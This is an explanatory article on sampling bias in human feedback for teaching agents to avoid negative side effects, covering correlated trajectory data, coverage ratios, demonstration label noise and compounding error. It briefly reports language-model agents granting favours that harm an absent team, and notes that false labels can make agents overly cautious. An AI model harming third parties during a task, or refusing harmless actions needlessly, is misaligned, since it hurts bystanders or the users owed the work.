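# Sampling bias in human feedback for learning safe behaviour: correlated states and incomplete demonstrations

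## How does an agent learn from people which actions to avoid?

An autonomous agent is a robot or program that chooses its own actions to carry out a task. People can teach it which actions cause harm by approving or rejecting what it does, by stopping it and supplying a better action, or by performing the task themselves while it observes. The agent then fits a rule to this feedback and applies the rule in situations that nobody has judged. Sampling bias arises when the judged situations do not represent the ones the agent will meet later. This bias is common because feedback tends to come from situations the agent or the person happened to encounter.

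*Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) illustrates the underlying problem with a robot that has to push a box from one place in a room to another as quickly as possible. The robot plans its route with a model of the room's layout, the effect of each move and the time each move takes. The model doesn't include the fact that pushing the box over a rug dirties the rug. If the quickest route crosses the rug, the robot takes it, and the result counts as a success under the model.

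Designers cannot specify every harm in the model beforehand, because harms are hard to foresee and some depend on a particular user's tastes. People also use products in places unlike those where the makers tested them. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, describe a robot vacuum cleaner that caught the hair of a person lying on the floor, a fault that emerged only once the product was in use in Asia. The agent therefore has to learn some of what to avoid after it is deployed, from information that people supply.

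### States, actions and side effects

The robot's model is a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of acting step by step. A state is the agent's representation of its situation at one moment. For the box-pushing robot, a state has four entries: two coordinates on a 15 by 15 grid, whether the robot is pushing the box, and the type of surface in the current cell. In each state the agent chooses an action, such as moving to a neighbouring cell. For each state and action, the model gives a reward and the probability of each next state. In this task the reward is a penalty of one unit of time per action.

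A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one run of the task. The primary policy is the one that is best for the assigned task before the agent has learned anything about side effects. In the robot example, the primary policy is to go over the rug.

The state includes the surface type, although the task doesn't use it, so the robot can tell rug from bare floor and lacks only a penalty that depends on the surface. The method needs this information. When Saisubramanian and colleagues removed the surface type from the state, the robot became worse at avoiding damage because it could no longer tell harmful pushes from harmless ones. *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) studies this harder case, in which the state itself is incomplete, and uses feedback to predict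 where the agent should ask for help.

A negative side effect is an undesired effect of an agent's action that its model of the task leaves out. The formal definition in the 2022 paper starts with a function N(ζ, E), which gives the probability that the side effect occurs over a whole trajectory ζ in an environment E. This definition covers harm that builds up over many moves, such as a path worn into a lawn by repeated crossings.

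The learning method covers a much narrower range of side effects, only those that appear immediately after a single action in a single state, which the paper calls Markovian. They must also be deterministic, meaning that the same action in the same state always causes them. They must be undesirable but not safety-critical, and they must not prevent the agent from finishing its task. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) keeps the core of this definition, using the phrase "immediate, undesired, unmodeled effects".

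These limits make the learning problem tractable. Because the harm is immediate, a person can judge one action at a time, and the agent can attach each judgement to one state and one action. The harm is also deterministic, so one accurate judgement per pair is enough. However, the limits mean that the method doesn't cover the worn lawn, unless the total harm is the sum of the harms from single steps.

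A penalty function, R_N(s, a), assigns a penalty for the harm caused by taking action a in state s, based on how much the user minds that harm. In the box-pushing experiments, the true penalty is 10 for pushing the box over one type of surface (severe harm), 5 for pushing it over another (mild harm) and 0 otherwise. The robot starts without this function and has to learn an approximation of it.

### From feedback to a new plan

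*A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2020) introduced the three-step procedure, which the 2022 paper extends.

1. The agent collects feedback. Each piece of feedback becomes a record of a state, an action and a penalty.
2. The agent fits a model that predicts the penalty from features of the state, so that it also has a figure for states without feedback.
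3. The agent plans again, with the predicted penalty added to its original model as a separate objective.

Most of the learned penalties come from the second step, since no person could judge every action in every cell. Saisubramanian and colleagues use a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. For the box-pushing robot, they give the forest only two features of the state, whether the robot is pushing the box and what the surface is. They leave out the coordinates, so a penalty learned on one patch of rug applies to every other patch. This works because dirt depends on surface type, not location. If the harm had depended on location, the same features would have spread the penalty to the wrong cells.

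In the third step, the agent puts the task ahead of the penalty and reduces harm only as far as the task permits. The paper gives practical reasons for this ordering. Time spent pushing a box and the cost of cleaning a rug are measured in different units, so any weighting of one against the other would need careful tuning. Keeping the two objectives separate also protects the original task model, which the designers have already tested, from errors in the learned penalty.

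Under a strict ranking, the agent could rarely avoid harm, because the robot could go round the rug only if the detour did not reduce its expected task reward. The method therefore allows some slack, the loss in task performance that the agent may accept to avoid side effects. If V* is the best expected reward for the task and δ is the slack, the agent considers all policies whose expected reward is at least V* − δ and picks the one with the lowest expected penalty.

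The paper also gives a way to compute the smallest slack that avoids all harm. The agent solves the task once with every action available and once with all the harmful actions disabled, and the slack is the difference in expected reward. Suppose the fastest route takes 20 moves and the fastest route round the rug takes 24. Ignoring discounting, the slack is 4. If the rug covers the whole floor, no harmless route exists and the user has to choose the slack; for rooms of this kind, the paper uses 15% of the expected cost of the task. The calculation requires knowing which actions are harmful, so an agent that has only a learned penalty is limited by its feedback.

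The ranking is also why the definition excludes catastrophic harm. An agent that puts its task first will cause a side effect whenever avoiding it would reduce its task performance by more than the slack. People may accept this when the side effect is a stained rug, but they would not when it is an injured pedestrian. The survey by the same three authors states that the approach is unsuitable for safety-critical consequences.

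Other work weighs the task against harm directly. Anand and Saisubramanian combine the two objectives in one reward, θ₁R_T(s, a) + θ₂R_N(s, a), where R_T is the reward for the task, R_N is the reward term for avoiding harm, and the weights θ₁ and θ₂ set the priorities. Both weights are 1 in their experiments. A weighted sum sets no fixed limit on how much of the task the agent gives up to avoid harm. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) applies an explicit penalty to a newer kind of agent, language-model agents that do favours for one another. Some of these favours harm an absent team. With the penalty, the harmful share of favours designed as traps fell from 43.9% to 24.1%, while the rate of granting favours fell from 77.5% to 70.5%.

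### Kinds of feedback and the labels they yield

The first step can take several forms, which differ in who chooses the states and what number the agent records. Only some forms reveal the true penalty. For the others, Saisubramanian and colleagues have the agent record 0 for an acceptable action and a fixed penalty k for an unacceptable one. They set k to the largest penalty in the problem, which is 10 for the box-pushing robot.

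| Feedback | What chooses the states | Label the agent records |
|---|---|---|
| Random query | Chance | The true penalty of the queried action |
| Strict approval | Chance | k if the action causes any harm, otherwise 0 |
| Lenient approval | Chance | k if the action causes severe harm, otherwise 0 |
| Correction | The agent's primary policy, redirected by each interruption | 0 for an action the person lets pass; after an interruption, 0 for the action the person supplies and k for all others in that state |
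| Demonstration with action mismatch | The demonstrator | k for the primary policy's action where it differs from the demonstrator's, 0 where the two agree |
| Exploration | The agent's primary policy, mixed with random actions | The true penalty of the action taken |

In a random query, the agent picks a state and an action at random and asks an oracle for the exact penalty. An oracle is the source of feedback in an experiment, often a program that stands in for a person. Saisubramanian and colleagues treat this as an ideal case, since few people could put an exact figure on the harm of a randomly chosen action. Approval is easier to give because the person only has to accept or reject the action, but it doesn't record how severe the harm is. If a push over the surface causes mild harm with a true penalty of 5, a random query yields 5, strict approval overstates the penalty as 10, and lenient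 approval hides the harm by recording 0. Both forms of approval also require a person to judge an action in isolation, without knowing what the agent is trying to do.

In correction, a person watches the agent carry out its primary policy, so they see each action in context, and steps in when an action is unacceptable. The agent takes the action the person supplies and continues until it reaches the goal or is interrupted again. It records the supplied action as having no penalty, even if every action in that state does harm and the person could only choose the least harmful one. It gives every other action in that state the full penalty k, including any that would have been harmless. Somebody also has to watch the whole run, which may be impractical in many settings.

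A demonstration is easier to provide. The person performs the task from start to finish, and the agent uses this only as evidence about harm, not as behaviour to copy. It compares each step with what its primary policy would have done in the same state. If the actions differ, the state is an action mismatch, and the agent guesses that its own action was harmful. The guess can be wrong, since a person who walks to the left of a table when the robot would have gone to the right has not shown that the right side is dangerous. The paper is not quite consistent about which actions are presumed harmful. Its definition penalises the agent's own mismatched action, but its later discussion of bias describes every action other than the demonstrated one as presumed unacceptable.

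An agent that learns by exploration needs no help from people during learning. It follows its primary policy but takes a random action with some fixed probability, and it receives the true penalty for each action. The 2022 experiments set this probability at 0.1 (conservative), 0.5 (moderate) and 0.9 (radical). Someone still has to build the penalties into a simulator or accept that the agent will cause real harm while it learns.

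Ramakrishnan and colleagues had compared a similar set of feedback types four years earlier, but two of their definitions differ. Their strict oracle accepts only the best action in each state, while their lenient oracle accepts any action whose loss of task value stays below a cutoff. Saisubramanian and colleagues instead use "strict" and "lenient" to refer to the severity of a side effect. The 2018 paper also includes a fuller form of demonstration, in which the agent goes back to the oracle after the run and asks, for each mismatch, whether its own action would have been acceptable. The agent then doesn't have to guess what a mismatch means, but it gets no information about new states.

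Later work by Anand and Saisubramanian includes more feedback formats, such as corrections in which the person also states how severe the harm was, and rankings in which the person picks the safer of two actions. The agent marks the rejected action as unacceptable even when both were safe. In the 2022 results, the choice of format made a large difference to the agent's behaviour.

### Why the source of the states matters

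Fitting a penalty function to labelled examples is supervised learning, in which a program learns to predict answers from examples that include the answer. The standard theory of supervised learning assumes that the examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that no draw influences another and that every draw comes from the same probability distribution. Repeated rolls of one die are i.i.d. even if the die is loaded, because the outcomes do not have to be equally likely.

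Random queries come close to this ideal, because every state-action pair has the same chance of being selected. The queries are not fully independent, since the agent never asks about the same pair twice. With many pairs and few queries, however, the difference is negligible.

The assumption matters because it lets a program estimate the expected squared error over the states and actions that the agent will meet in use, which is the error the user cares about. Suppose f is a fixed candidate penalty function and the feedback consists of n examples with labels y₁ to yₙ. The program can compute the average squared error on those examples, (1/n) Σ (f(sᵢ, aᵢ) − yᵢ)². If the examples are independent draws from the distribution that the agent will meet in use, this average is an unbiased estimate of the expected squared error. Its variance is σ²/n, where σ² is the variance of the squared error on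 a single example, so more feedback makes the estimate more accurate at a known rate.

If the examples are not independent, n of them may carry far less information than n independent draws would, and the σ²/n formula no longer holds. If they come from a different distribution than the one the agent meets in use, the average converges to the wrong value as n grows. In *Blind Spot Detection for Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer*, Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2020) call such a difference between training and test distributions covariate shift, which is the established term.

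Cross-validation, the usual safeguard against a bad fit, does not detect a shift of this kind. Saisubramanian and colleagues use three-fold cross-validation to choose the settings of their random forest. They split the feedback into three parts, fit the forest on two and measure its error on the third, holding out each part in turn. Because the held-out part comes from the same feedback as the other two, a low error on it is good evidence about states like those already in the feedback but no evidence about other states.

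## Why is feedback collected along a trajectory not independent and identically distributed?

Feedback collected along a trajectory breaks the i.i.d. assumption in two ways. The labels are dependent because neighbouring states resemble each other, so each label adds less information than an independent one would. The labels also come from the states that one policy visits, while the agent will use the learned penalty under another policy.

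Studies of side effects and blind spots often treat dependence and mismatch as one problem. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe dependence when they write that "the samples are not i.i.d., as the visited states are correlated". But they explain why some kinds of feedback worked better than others by pointing to the regions each kind reached, which is a matter of mismatch. Ramakrishnan and colleagues mention both in a single sentence. The difference matters in practice because more labels from the same policy make up for dependence but not for mismatch in states that the policy never visits.

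Correlation between samples and sampling from the wrong distribution can each occur without the other. Suppose the box-pushing robot collects feedback under its primary policy, which crosses the rug, and later switches to a route around the rug. If it keeps one random step from each of 7,000 separate runs of the primary policy, the labels are independent and identically distributed, but they cover a route the robot no longer takes. If it keeps every step from a few runs of the later policy, the states come from the right route, but many consecutive ones are nearly identical.

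| How the agent gathers labels | Dependence | Mismatch with the later policy |
|---|---|---|
| Every step of a few runs of the later policy | Yes | No |
| One random step from each of many runs of the primary policy | No | Yes |
| Random queries over all states and actions | Almost none | Yes, but every state and action can appear |
| Every step of a few runs of the primary policy | Yes | Yes |

Corrections and exploration fall in the last row. Demonstrations do too, except that the demonstrator's policy takes the place of the primary policy.

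### How many independent labels is a trajectory worth?

A robot that pushes a box across a wide rug gets the same label at every step, and after the first few steps the labels tell it little that is new. Statisticians measure this loss with the effective sample size, the number of independent labels that would estimate an average equally precisely. The general formula, which Zaytsev, Koldasbayeva and Serov (2026), in *Reliable Risk Estimation with Kernel Mean Matching under Dependent Sampling*, use in their analysis, is

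n_eff = n / (1 + 2 Σ (1 − k/n) ρₖ),

where the sum runs from k = 1 to n − 1 and ρₖ is the correlation between values k steps apart.

The simplest case is a first-order autoregressive sequence, in which each value depends on the previous one plus fresh noise. If neighbours have correlation ρ, values k steps apart have correlation ρᵏ. In a long sequence the sum then approaches ρ/(1 − ρ), and the formula reduces to

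n_eff = n(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ).

The largest budget of human feedback in the 2022 experiments was 7,000 queries. If 7,000 labels came from a sequence with ρ = 0.9, they would estimate an average only as precisely as 7,000 × 0.1/1.9, or about 368, independent labels. The standard error would be 4.4 times as large as with 7,000 independent labels. The equivalent number of independent labels would be about 2,333 at ρ = 0.5 and about 35 at ρ = 0.99. These values of ρ are illustrative and were not measured in the experiments.

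Correlation reduces the effective sample size by a constant factor, so more data makes up for it. At ρ = 0.9 the agent needs 19 times as many labels, or 133,000, to match 7,000 independent ones. *Scaling Laws are Redundancy Laws* (2025) reports an experiment with the same pattern in models trained on autoregressive data. At a given n, errors were larger when the correlation was higher, but they fell at a similar rate at every level of correlation. Plotting the error against n(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ) instead of n made the curves for the different correlations coincide.

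The ρ in the formula is the correlation of the quantity being averaged, here the squared error of the penalty function at each step. It can be lower than the correlation between the states. Zaytsev and colleagues show that a quantity that varies smoothly with the state stays correlated for about as long as the states do, while one that varies sharply loses its correlation sooner. For example, the robot's position changes slowly on any floor, but the penalty function's errors would be far less correlated on a patchwork of small mats than on one large rug.

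The formula also applies only to estimating an average, and fitting a model can be easier or harder than that. In *Learning with little mixing*, Ziemann and Tu (2022) prove that a least-squares fit to dependent data can reach the same order of error as a fit to independent data after an initial period. Their proof requires, among other conditions, that the model can represent the true function. *Sharp Rates in Dependent Learning Theory* (2024) gives a related result, in which the main term of the error does not directly depend on how slowly dependence in the sequence decays. Neither result applies directly to the random forest in the 2022 experiments, which grows its trees one split at a time instead of finding the best fit in a fixed class of functions.

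Guarantees that must hold for every model in a class are more demanding. *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift* (Poudel, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, divides a sequence into blocks long enough to be nearly independent and counts the blocks as the effective sample size. *Beyond the Independence Assumption* (2026) uses the same idea for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. Suppose the surroundings switch between two conditions with probability 0.05 at each step, in either direction. Neighbouring steps then have correlation 0.9, so by the simple formula 7,000 steps again count as 368 independent ones when estimating how common each condition is. Poudel's method requires blocks of 96 steps, which leaves only 72 blocks.

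Repetition is even more wasteful in the side-effect experiments, where one accurate label per state and action is enough. A robot that follows the same corridor on every run soon stops learning, however many labels it collects.

### Rare states arrive in clusters

Dependence matters most for rare dangers, because an agent tends either to spend several steps in a row in a dangerous region or never to enter it. Suppose 2% of runs enter such a region and each of those runs spends 5 of its 100 steps there. The region accounts for 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001 of all steps.

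Fifty runs give 5,000 labels, of which 5 on average come from the region, but the probability that all fifty runs miss it is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. If the agent instead drew 5,000 states independently with the same average frequency, the average would still be 5, but the probability of missing the region would be 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. The probability is higher for the runs because their labels from the region come five at a time, so a typical set of fifty runs has either none or at least five.

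To reduce the risk of a miss to 0.7%, the agent would need 248 runs, or 24,800 labels, about five times as many as with independent draws. Keeping only one step in five would reduce the correlation between the remaining labels but not the risk of a miss, because the number of runs would be the same.

The relevant count here is the number of separate visits. *Nearly Instance-Optimal Parameter Recovery from Many Trajectories via Hellinger Localization* (2025) analyses learning from several trajectories, with data correlated within each trajectory but independent between trajectories. For m trajectories of T steps, the effective sample size in published bounds can be m, mT divided by the time the process takes to become nearly independent of its past, or the full mT, depending on the assumptions. For the fifty runs, this gives a range of 50 to 5,000. For the narrower task of estimating how often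 the agent is in the dangerous region, the effective sample size can be calculated from the variance and is about 1,020.

*Conditional Flow Matching for Transport Between Markov Processes* (2026) formalizes the problem by constructing two models that differ only in a region that a slow-moving process may not enter for a long time. Until the process enters it, the observations fit both models equally well, so no method of analysis can reliably tell them apart. A longer trajectory solves this problem because the process eventually enters the region, but it doesn't help if the policy never goes there. An agent that has no labels from a region cannot tell from its labels alone whether it will eventually enter the region or never will.

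### How far does the feedback cover the later policy?

The visitation distribution of a policy records how often each state and action occurs when the agent follows it. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, define it for states as an average over the T steps of a run:

d_π(s) = (1/T) Σ P(sₜ = s when the agent follows π).

Each penalty is assigned to a state-action pair, so the comparison must also include actions. If π(a | s) is the probability that the policy chooses action a in state s, the frequency of the pair is d_π(s, a) = d_π(s) π(a | s). A person who watches the robot cross a cell without interrupting has approved one action there, but the agent still has no label for moving in any other direction from that cell.

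The coverage ratio compares the later policy with the collected feedback:

C = the largest value of d_later(s, a) / d_data(s, a),

taken over all the states and actions that the later policy reaches. Suppose a move through one cell on the way round the rug accounts for 4% of the later policy's steps but only 0.1% of the feedback. The ratio for that move is 40. Among 7,000 labels, about 7 concern the move, whereas the later policy would have produced 280. If the feedback distribution gives the move no weight at all, the ratio is infinite, and collecting 7 million labels in the same way would still produce none for it.

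A large ratio often results from learning itself. The robot collects labels along its primary policy, learns that pushing the box over the rug is harmful, and plans a route that avoids the rug. The new route passes through cells with few or no labels, and the more the plan changes, the larger the ratio can become. Spencer and colleagues describe the same circularity for robots that imitate an expert, where the states a robot will meet depend on the policy it has yet to learn.

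When the ratio d_later(s, a)/d_data(s, a) is finite, the agent can correct its estimate of the error by multiplying the squared error on each label by this ratio. Each of the 7 labels in the example then counts 40 times. The weighted average is centred on the error under the later policy, but it depends heavily on a few labels. In the bound that Zaytsev and colleagues prove, the sampling error is proportional to the upper limit on the ratio and to 1/√n_eff, where n_eff is the effective sample size. Doubling the limit therefore quadruples the effective sample size needed for the same guarantee. The theorem requires a finite limit, and where the ratio is infinite there are no labels to weight.

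Zaytsev and colleagues also tested dependence and mismatch separately on air-quality and weather records. They estimated averages at one set of monitoring stations from measurements at others, reweighting the measurements to resemble the new setting. They then kept each estimate fixed and changed only the sample size used to calculate its error margin. For ozone levels, margins meant to contain the true average 95% of the time did so in 58% of trials when calculated as if the measurements were independent, and in 97% when calculated with the effective sample size.

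The correction was less successful on the weather data, the test with the most extreme geographical shift, where the researchers estimated a prediction model's average error. The share of margins that contained the true value rose from 50% to 71%, well short of the target. They name limited overlap between the two sets of stations and violations of their statistical assumptions as possible causes. Correcting for dependence widens the margin but does not change the estimate, so it cannot remove an error caused by mismatch. *Adaptive deep nonparametric regression from dependent data under covariate shift* (2026) also studies dependence combined with mismatch, where the training and test data come from two dependent sequences with different distributions.

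Poudel gives a formal result for training data that never include the relevant conditions. His model has a calm regime and a crisis regime, and he compares two possible worlds that produce identical data in calm periods but behave differently in a crisis. If the training data are all calm, the expected excess error in at least one of the worlds stays above a fixed floor, however large the sample. Once the training data include some crisis periods, the worst-case excess error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n_eff.

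The same reasoning applies to the robot, except that its policy, rather than chance, keeps the region out of the data. Suppose two worlds produce identical labels, but the true penalty in an unvisited region is 0 in one and 10 in the other. Any prediction for that region is then wrong by at least 5 in one of the worlds. Spencer and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about imitation by assuming unlimited data, which removes dependence from the problem. If the expert skips some states and the robot cannot copy the expert exactly, a mistake may take the robot into states where it has no example of how to recover. They call this the hard regime. Where the ratio is finite, they use it to bound how much worse the robot performs because of its mistakes.

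This limit applies to learning from labels alone, and a learner can avoid it by assuming that certain states are alike. The penalty model for box pushing leaves out the coordinates, so the ratio can be finite for the features the model uses even when it is infinite for cells. Whether this is enough depends on whether the features capture everything that determines the harm, and labels from visited cells cannot show whether they do so in unvisited cells.

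### Why cross-validation can miss both problems

If cross-validation assigns individual steps to the training and test sets at random, it separates neighbouring steps from the same run. In three-fold cross-validation, 8 out of 9 held-out steps will have at least one immediate neighbour in the training set. The model can then score well by copying the neighbour's label, which it could not do on a new run. Zaytsev and colleagues warn that ignoring such dependence can make an evaluation too optimistic.

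In the clustering example, the chance that exactly one of the fifty runs enters the dangerous region is about 37%. Suppose it does, and each of the five steps there has a true penalty of 10. If the program splits the data by step, a held-out dangerous step almost always has another step from the same visit in the training set (with probability 80/81), so the model may predict the penalty correctly. If the program keeps each run whole, the model has to predict all five steps with no training data from the region. If it predicts 0, the squared error is 100 on each of the five steps, which adds 0.1 to the average over all 5,000 steps. This small increase gives the designer some sign of the problem, which splitting by step would probably have hidden.

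Splitting the data randomly by step is most misleading when the model's features can identify individual places. It would have little effect on the random forest for box pushing, because that model's two features have only a few combinations and most of these occur in many runs. A forest that also used the coordinates could learn the label of each patch of floor, which would lower its cross-validation error under this split. Because the settings are chosen using that error, they could be chosen badly too.

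Because blind spots are rare in their data, Ramakrishnan and colleagues also repeat the examples of them until the two classes are the same size. They then run three-fold cross-validation on the enlarged data. If the program makes the copies before it splits the data, the same example can end up in both the training and the test set. For the final model, they set aside 30% of the data before making copies and use it to choose a cutoff, the probability above which the agent treats a state as a blind spot. They set the cutoff so that the predicted share of blind spots matches the share they estimate from the training data. Both shares come from the states included in the feedback, so the cutoff can be wrong for a policy that meets blind spots at a different rate.

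Splitting the data by whole run gives a fair estimate of the error on new runs of the policy that collected it, but doesn't measure the error in a region that no run entered. In the clustering example, there is a 36% chance that no run enters the region, and the cross-validation error can then be close to zero.

A model with a low error on held-out data can still drive a car badly. Spencer and colleagues describe a car that learns to brake by imitating human drivers. A driver who is braking at one moment is usually still braking at the next, so the car can predict the driver's action almost perfectly by repeating the previous one. This works just as well on held-out drives by the same people. But when the car drives itself and brakes by mistake, it keeps braking. Spencer and colleagues attribute such failures to the difference between the states that the driver visits and the states that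 the car visits, whereas earlier researchers had attributed them to a confusion of cause and effect.

Detecting mismatch requires information about where the later policy will go, which can be hard to get. Poudel tested this on 25 years of prices for ten stock indices. The mismatch he calculated afterwards, from the actual share of crisis days, had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the size of the change in prediction error. When he estimated the mismatch beforehand from the training data, the correlation was 0.08 and not statistically significant. A planning agent has an advantage over a stock-market forecaster because it chooses its own route and has a model of where its actions lead. Before it moves, the robot can calculate which cells its new plan will visit and compare them with its feedback, without needing new labels. This comparison depends on how the robot represents the state, so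 it cannot find a gap between two situations that look the same to the robot.

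## What do demonstrations fail to show?

A demonstration records what one person did on one run of a task. It gives an agent little information about the dangerous states that a competent person avoids, the actions the person could have taken but didn't, or how much harm those actions would have done. More varied runs can fill in missing states. But even a person who visited every state would show only one action on each visit, and wouldn't show how much harm the other actions would have done.

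### Missing danger, untried actions and unknown severity

A person who knows that the box dirties the rug pushes the box around it, so the record contains no state in which the robot pushes a box on the rug, where the harm occurs. The only evidence of the danger is one cell before the rug, where the robot's primary policy would have turned onto the rug but the person went straight on. The action-mismatch rule therefore assigns a penalty to a move made on bare floor. A penalty model whose only input is the current surface could learn from this label that pushing on bare floor is sometimes harmful, and it would learn nothing about rugs.

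A more skilled demonstrator leaves less evidence of danger in the record. If a person strays onto the rug in 1% of runs, there is about a 37% chance that 100 runs contain no such mistake. If a more careful person strays in 0.1% of runs, the chance is about 90%. A record without mistakes also lacks examples of recovery. For example, a driver who stays in lane for an hour never demonstrates how to steer back from the verge.

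In each state the person visits, the agent sees only one action. If the robot can move in four directions, a run through 28 different cells covers 28 of the 112 state-action pairs in those cells. Further runs by a person with fixed habits repeat the same 28 pairs. An action missing from the record may be harmful, slower than the one the person chose, or just as good, and the record looks the same in all three cases.

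The severity of harms is also missing, because the action-mismatch rule of Saisubramanian and colleagues assigns the same penalty to every presumed harm. An agent that must cross one of two harmful surfaces therefore has no reason to choose the less harmful one.

A demonstrator could in principle add this information by stating, in each state visited, how much worse every other action would have been. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analyse such annotations for agents that copy an expert. They construct a family of two-step problems in which the expert's first choice is random and hard to imitate. Annotating the expert's own runs doesn't reduce the number of runs the agent needs, which grows with the complexity of the problem. If the expert instead annotates the states that the agent reaches, a small number of runs is enough, however complex the problem.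 The problems are artificial, but they show that severity figures can be of little use when they cover only the states the expert visits.

### How action mismatch creates false labels

Harmless mismatches produce false labels, which Ramakrishnan and colleagues call action-mismatch noise. They warn that this noise can make an agent too cautious.

Suppose three corridors lead from a junction to the robot's goal. They are equally long and have bare floors, so taking any of them is acceptable. The robot's primary policy takes the middle corridor, and the person takes the left one. The robot correctly records 0 for going left but wrongly records 10 for going down the middle. Under the broader version of the rule, which penalises every action other than the demonstrated one, it also wrongly records 10 for going right.

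If the person chooses among the corridors at random, each demonstration that reaches the junction has a 2/3 chance of producing a false label for the middle one. After three such demonstrations, the chance of at least one false label is 26/27, or about 96%. If the person always goes left, every demonstration produces the same false label, so the agent has many labels that agree with each other but are all wrong.

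False labels can easily outnumber true ones, because harmful actions are usually rarer than harmless alternatives. For example, a person might demonstrate what to do in 100 states. In 5 of them, the robot's planned action is harmful and the person does something else. In 30, the robot plans one of three equally good actions and the person picks one of the three at random. In the other 65, the robot and the person agree. The agent will record 5 true mismatches and, on average, 20 false ones, so only a fifth of its penalties are for harmful actions.

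Ties of this kind are common on a grid. In an empty 15 by 15 room, an agent that moves in four directions has 40,116,600 shortest routes from one corner to the opposite one. Suppose its primary policy is to go right until it meets the wall and then up, while the person goes up first and then right. In each of the first 14 cells, the person moves up where the agent would have moved right. The agent therefore marks 14 of the run's 28 steps as harmful, even though the room contains nothing it could harm.

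The rule can also fail in the opposite direction. If the person doesn't know that the rug stains, or can't avoid it, they cross it. This matches the robot's policy, so the agent records the crossing as safe.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues try to correct the labels before training their model, using expectation maximization, a statistical procedure that alternates between estimating the true labels and estimating how often the recorded ones are wrong. This step matters more with action mismatch. A single "unacceptable" label from an oracle that judges the agent's action directly proves that the state is a blind spot, but a single mismatch does not. The procedure gets the most information from conflicting labels for the same state, which a demonstrator with fixed habits does not provide.

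Ramakrishnan and colleagues also test a condition that shows the agent the oracle's action in randomly chosen states, to separate the effect of false labels from the effect of bias in which states people visit. The labels in this condition contain action-mismatch noise, but the states do not come from a trajectory.

### How much can copying errors grow?

Most theory about demonstrations concerns imitation learning, in which the agent copies a human expert's behaviour instead of using it as evidence about harm. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, trains a model to predict the expert's action in each state. One mistake can lead to others, because it may take the agent into states the expert never visited.

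Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a bound on the resulting loss that grows with the square of the length of the task. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate it with its assumptions. Let ε be the probability that the agent's action differs from the expert's, averaged over the states that the expert visits in T steps, and let the cost of each step lie between 0 and 1. If J is the expected total cost of a policy, then

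J(agent) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε.

The bound holds because the agent is expected to disagree with the expert Tε times along the expert's route, so the probability that it disagrees at all is at most Tε. Until the first disagreement, it is where the expert would have been. Afterwards, it could incur the maximum cost of 1 at every remaining step, which adds at most T. Multiplying Tε by T gives T²ε.

With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, the bound is 100. That is also the largest total loss possible in 100 steps, so the bound guarantees nothing for an agent that copies 99% of the expert's actions correctly. If each error added 1 to the loss and did not affect later steps, the expected loss would be only Tε = 1.

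The worst case can occur. Ross and Bagnell give an example in which the agent incurs the full cost T with probability Tε and otherwise does as well as the expert. With the figures above, this could be an agent that always errs at the first step and nowhere else on the expert's route. Its average error rate is one in a hundred, but if the first mistake is irreversible, the agent incurs a cost of 1 at every step.

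Ross and colleagues also cite a less extreme example by Kääriäinen, in which a program predicts a sequence and uses each prediction as the input for the next. An error persists until a second error reverses it. For ε = 0.01 and T = 100, Kääriäinen's formula gives about 29 expected mistakes.

The extra cost has a smaller bound, uTε, when the error rate ε is measured in the states that the agent itself visits and a single wrong action, with the expert in control afterwards, adds at most u to the total cost. If the expert can quickly recover from the agent's mistakes, u is small. If one wrong action ruins the rest of the run, u can be as large as T and the bound is no better than before. DAgger, the method Ross and colleagues propose, collects the expert's actions in states that the agent reaches.

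### The dispute over compounding error

Later researchers accept the T²ε bound but disagree about how often agents come near it. Spencer and colleagues assume unlimited demonstrations and distinguish three regimes. In their analysis, the coverage ratio C compares how often the agent and the demonstrator visit each state.

| Regime | Can the agent represent the expert's policy? | Does the expert visit every state the agent will reach? | Bound on extra cost | Value for ε = 0.01, T = 100, u = 1 |
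|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Yes | Not required | 0, because ε can fall to 0 | 0 |
| "Goldilocks" | No | Yes, at least occasionally | The smaller of TCuε and T²ε | 5 if C = 5 |
| Hard | No | No | T²ε | 100 |

In the middle regime, coverage determines the size of the problem. At C = 5, the agent's extra cost is at most 5, but once C reaches 100, the ratio no longer improves on the general bound.

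Spencer and colleagues suspect that many real tasks belong in the middle regime, but the standard tests they ran belong in the easy one. They gave behaviour cloning 25 expert runs in each of seven simulated control tasks. It matched the expert's perfect score of 500 at balancing a pole, and scored 4,605 with a running robot against the expert's 4,487. With a four-legged robot, its average was clearly lower than the expert's, at 3,353 against 4,186, although the scores varied widely. They conclude that the benchmarks are too easy to reveal compounding error, and point to the failures that developers of self-driving cars have reported.

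Foster and colleagues reach a more favourable result with a finite number of demonstrations. They analyse behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss, which adds up log(1/p) over all recorded steps, where p is the probability that the agent's policy assigned to the expert's action. Suppose the expert always takes the same action in the same state, the set Π of candidate policies is finite and includes the expert's, and the total reward lies between 0 and R. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected reward lost after n demonstrations is at most

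8R log(2|Π|/δ)/n.

The length of the task doesn't appear in this formula. If every step can earn a reward of up to 1, then R = T and the loss grows in proportion to T. To keep the total loss the same, a task twice as long needs twice as many demonstrations, whereas the earlier analysis required four times as many.

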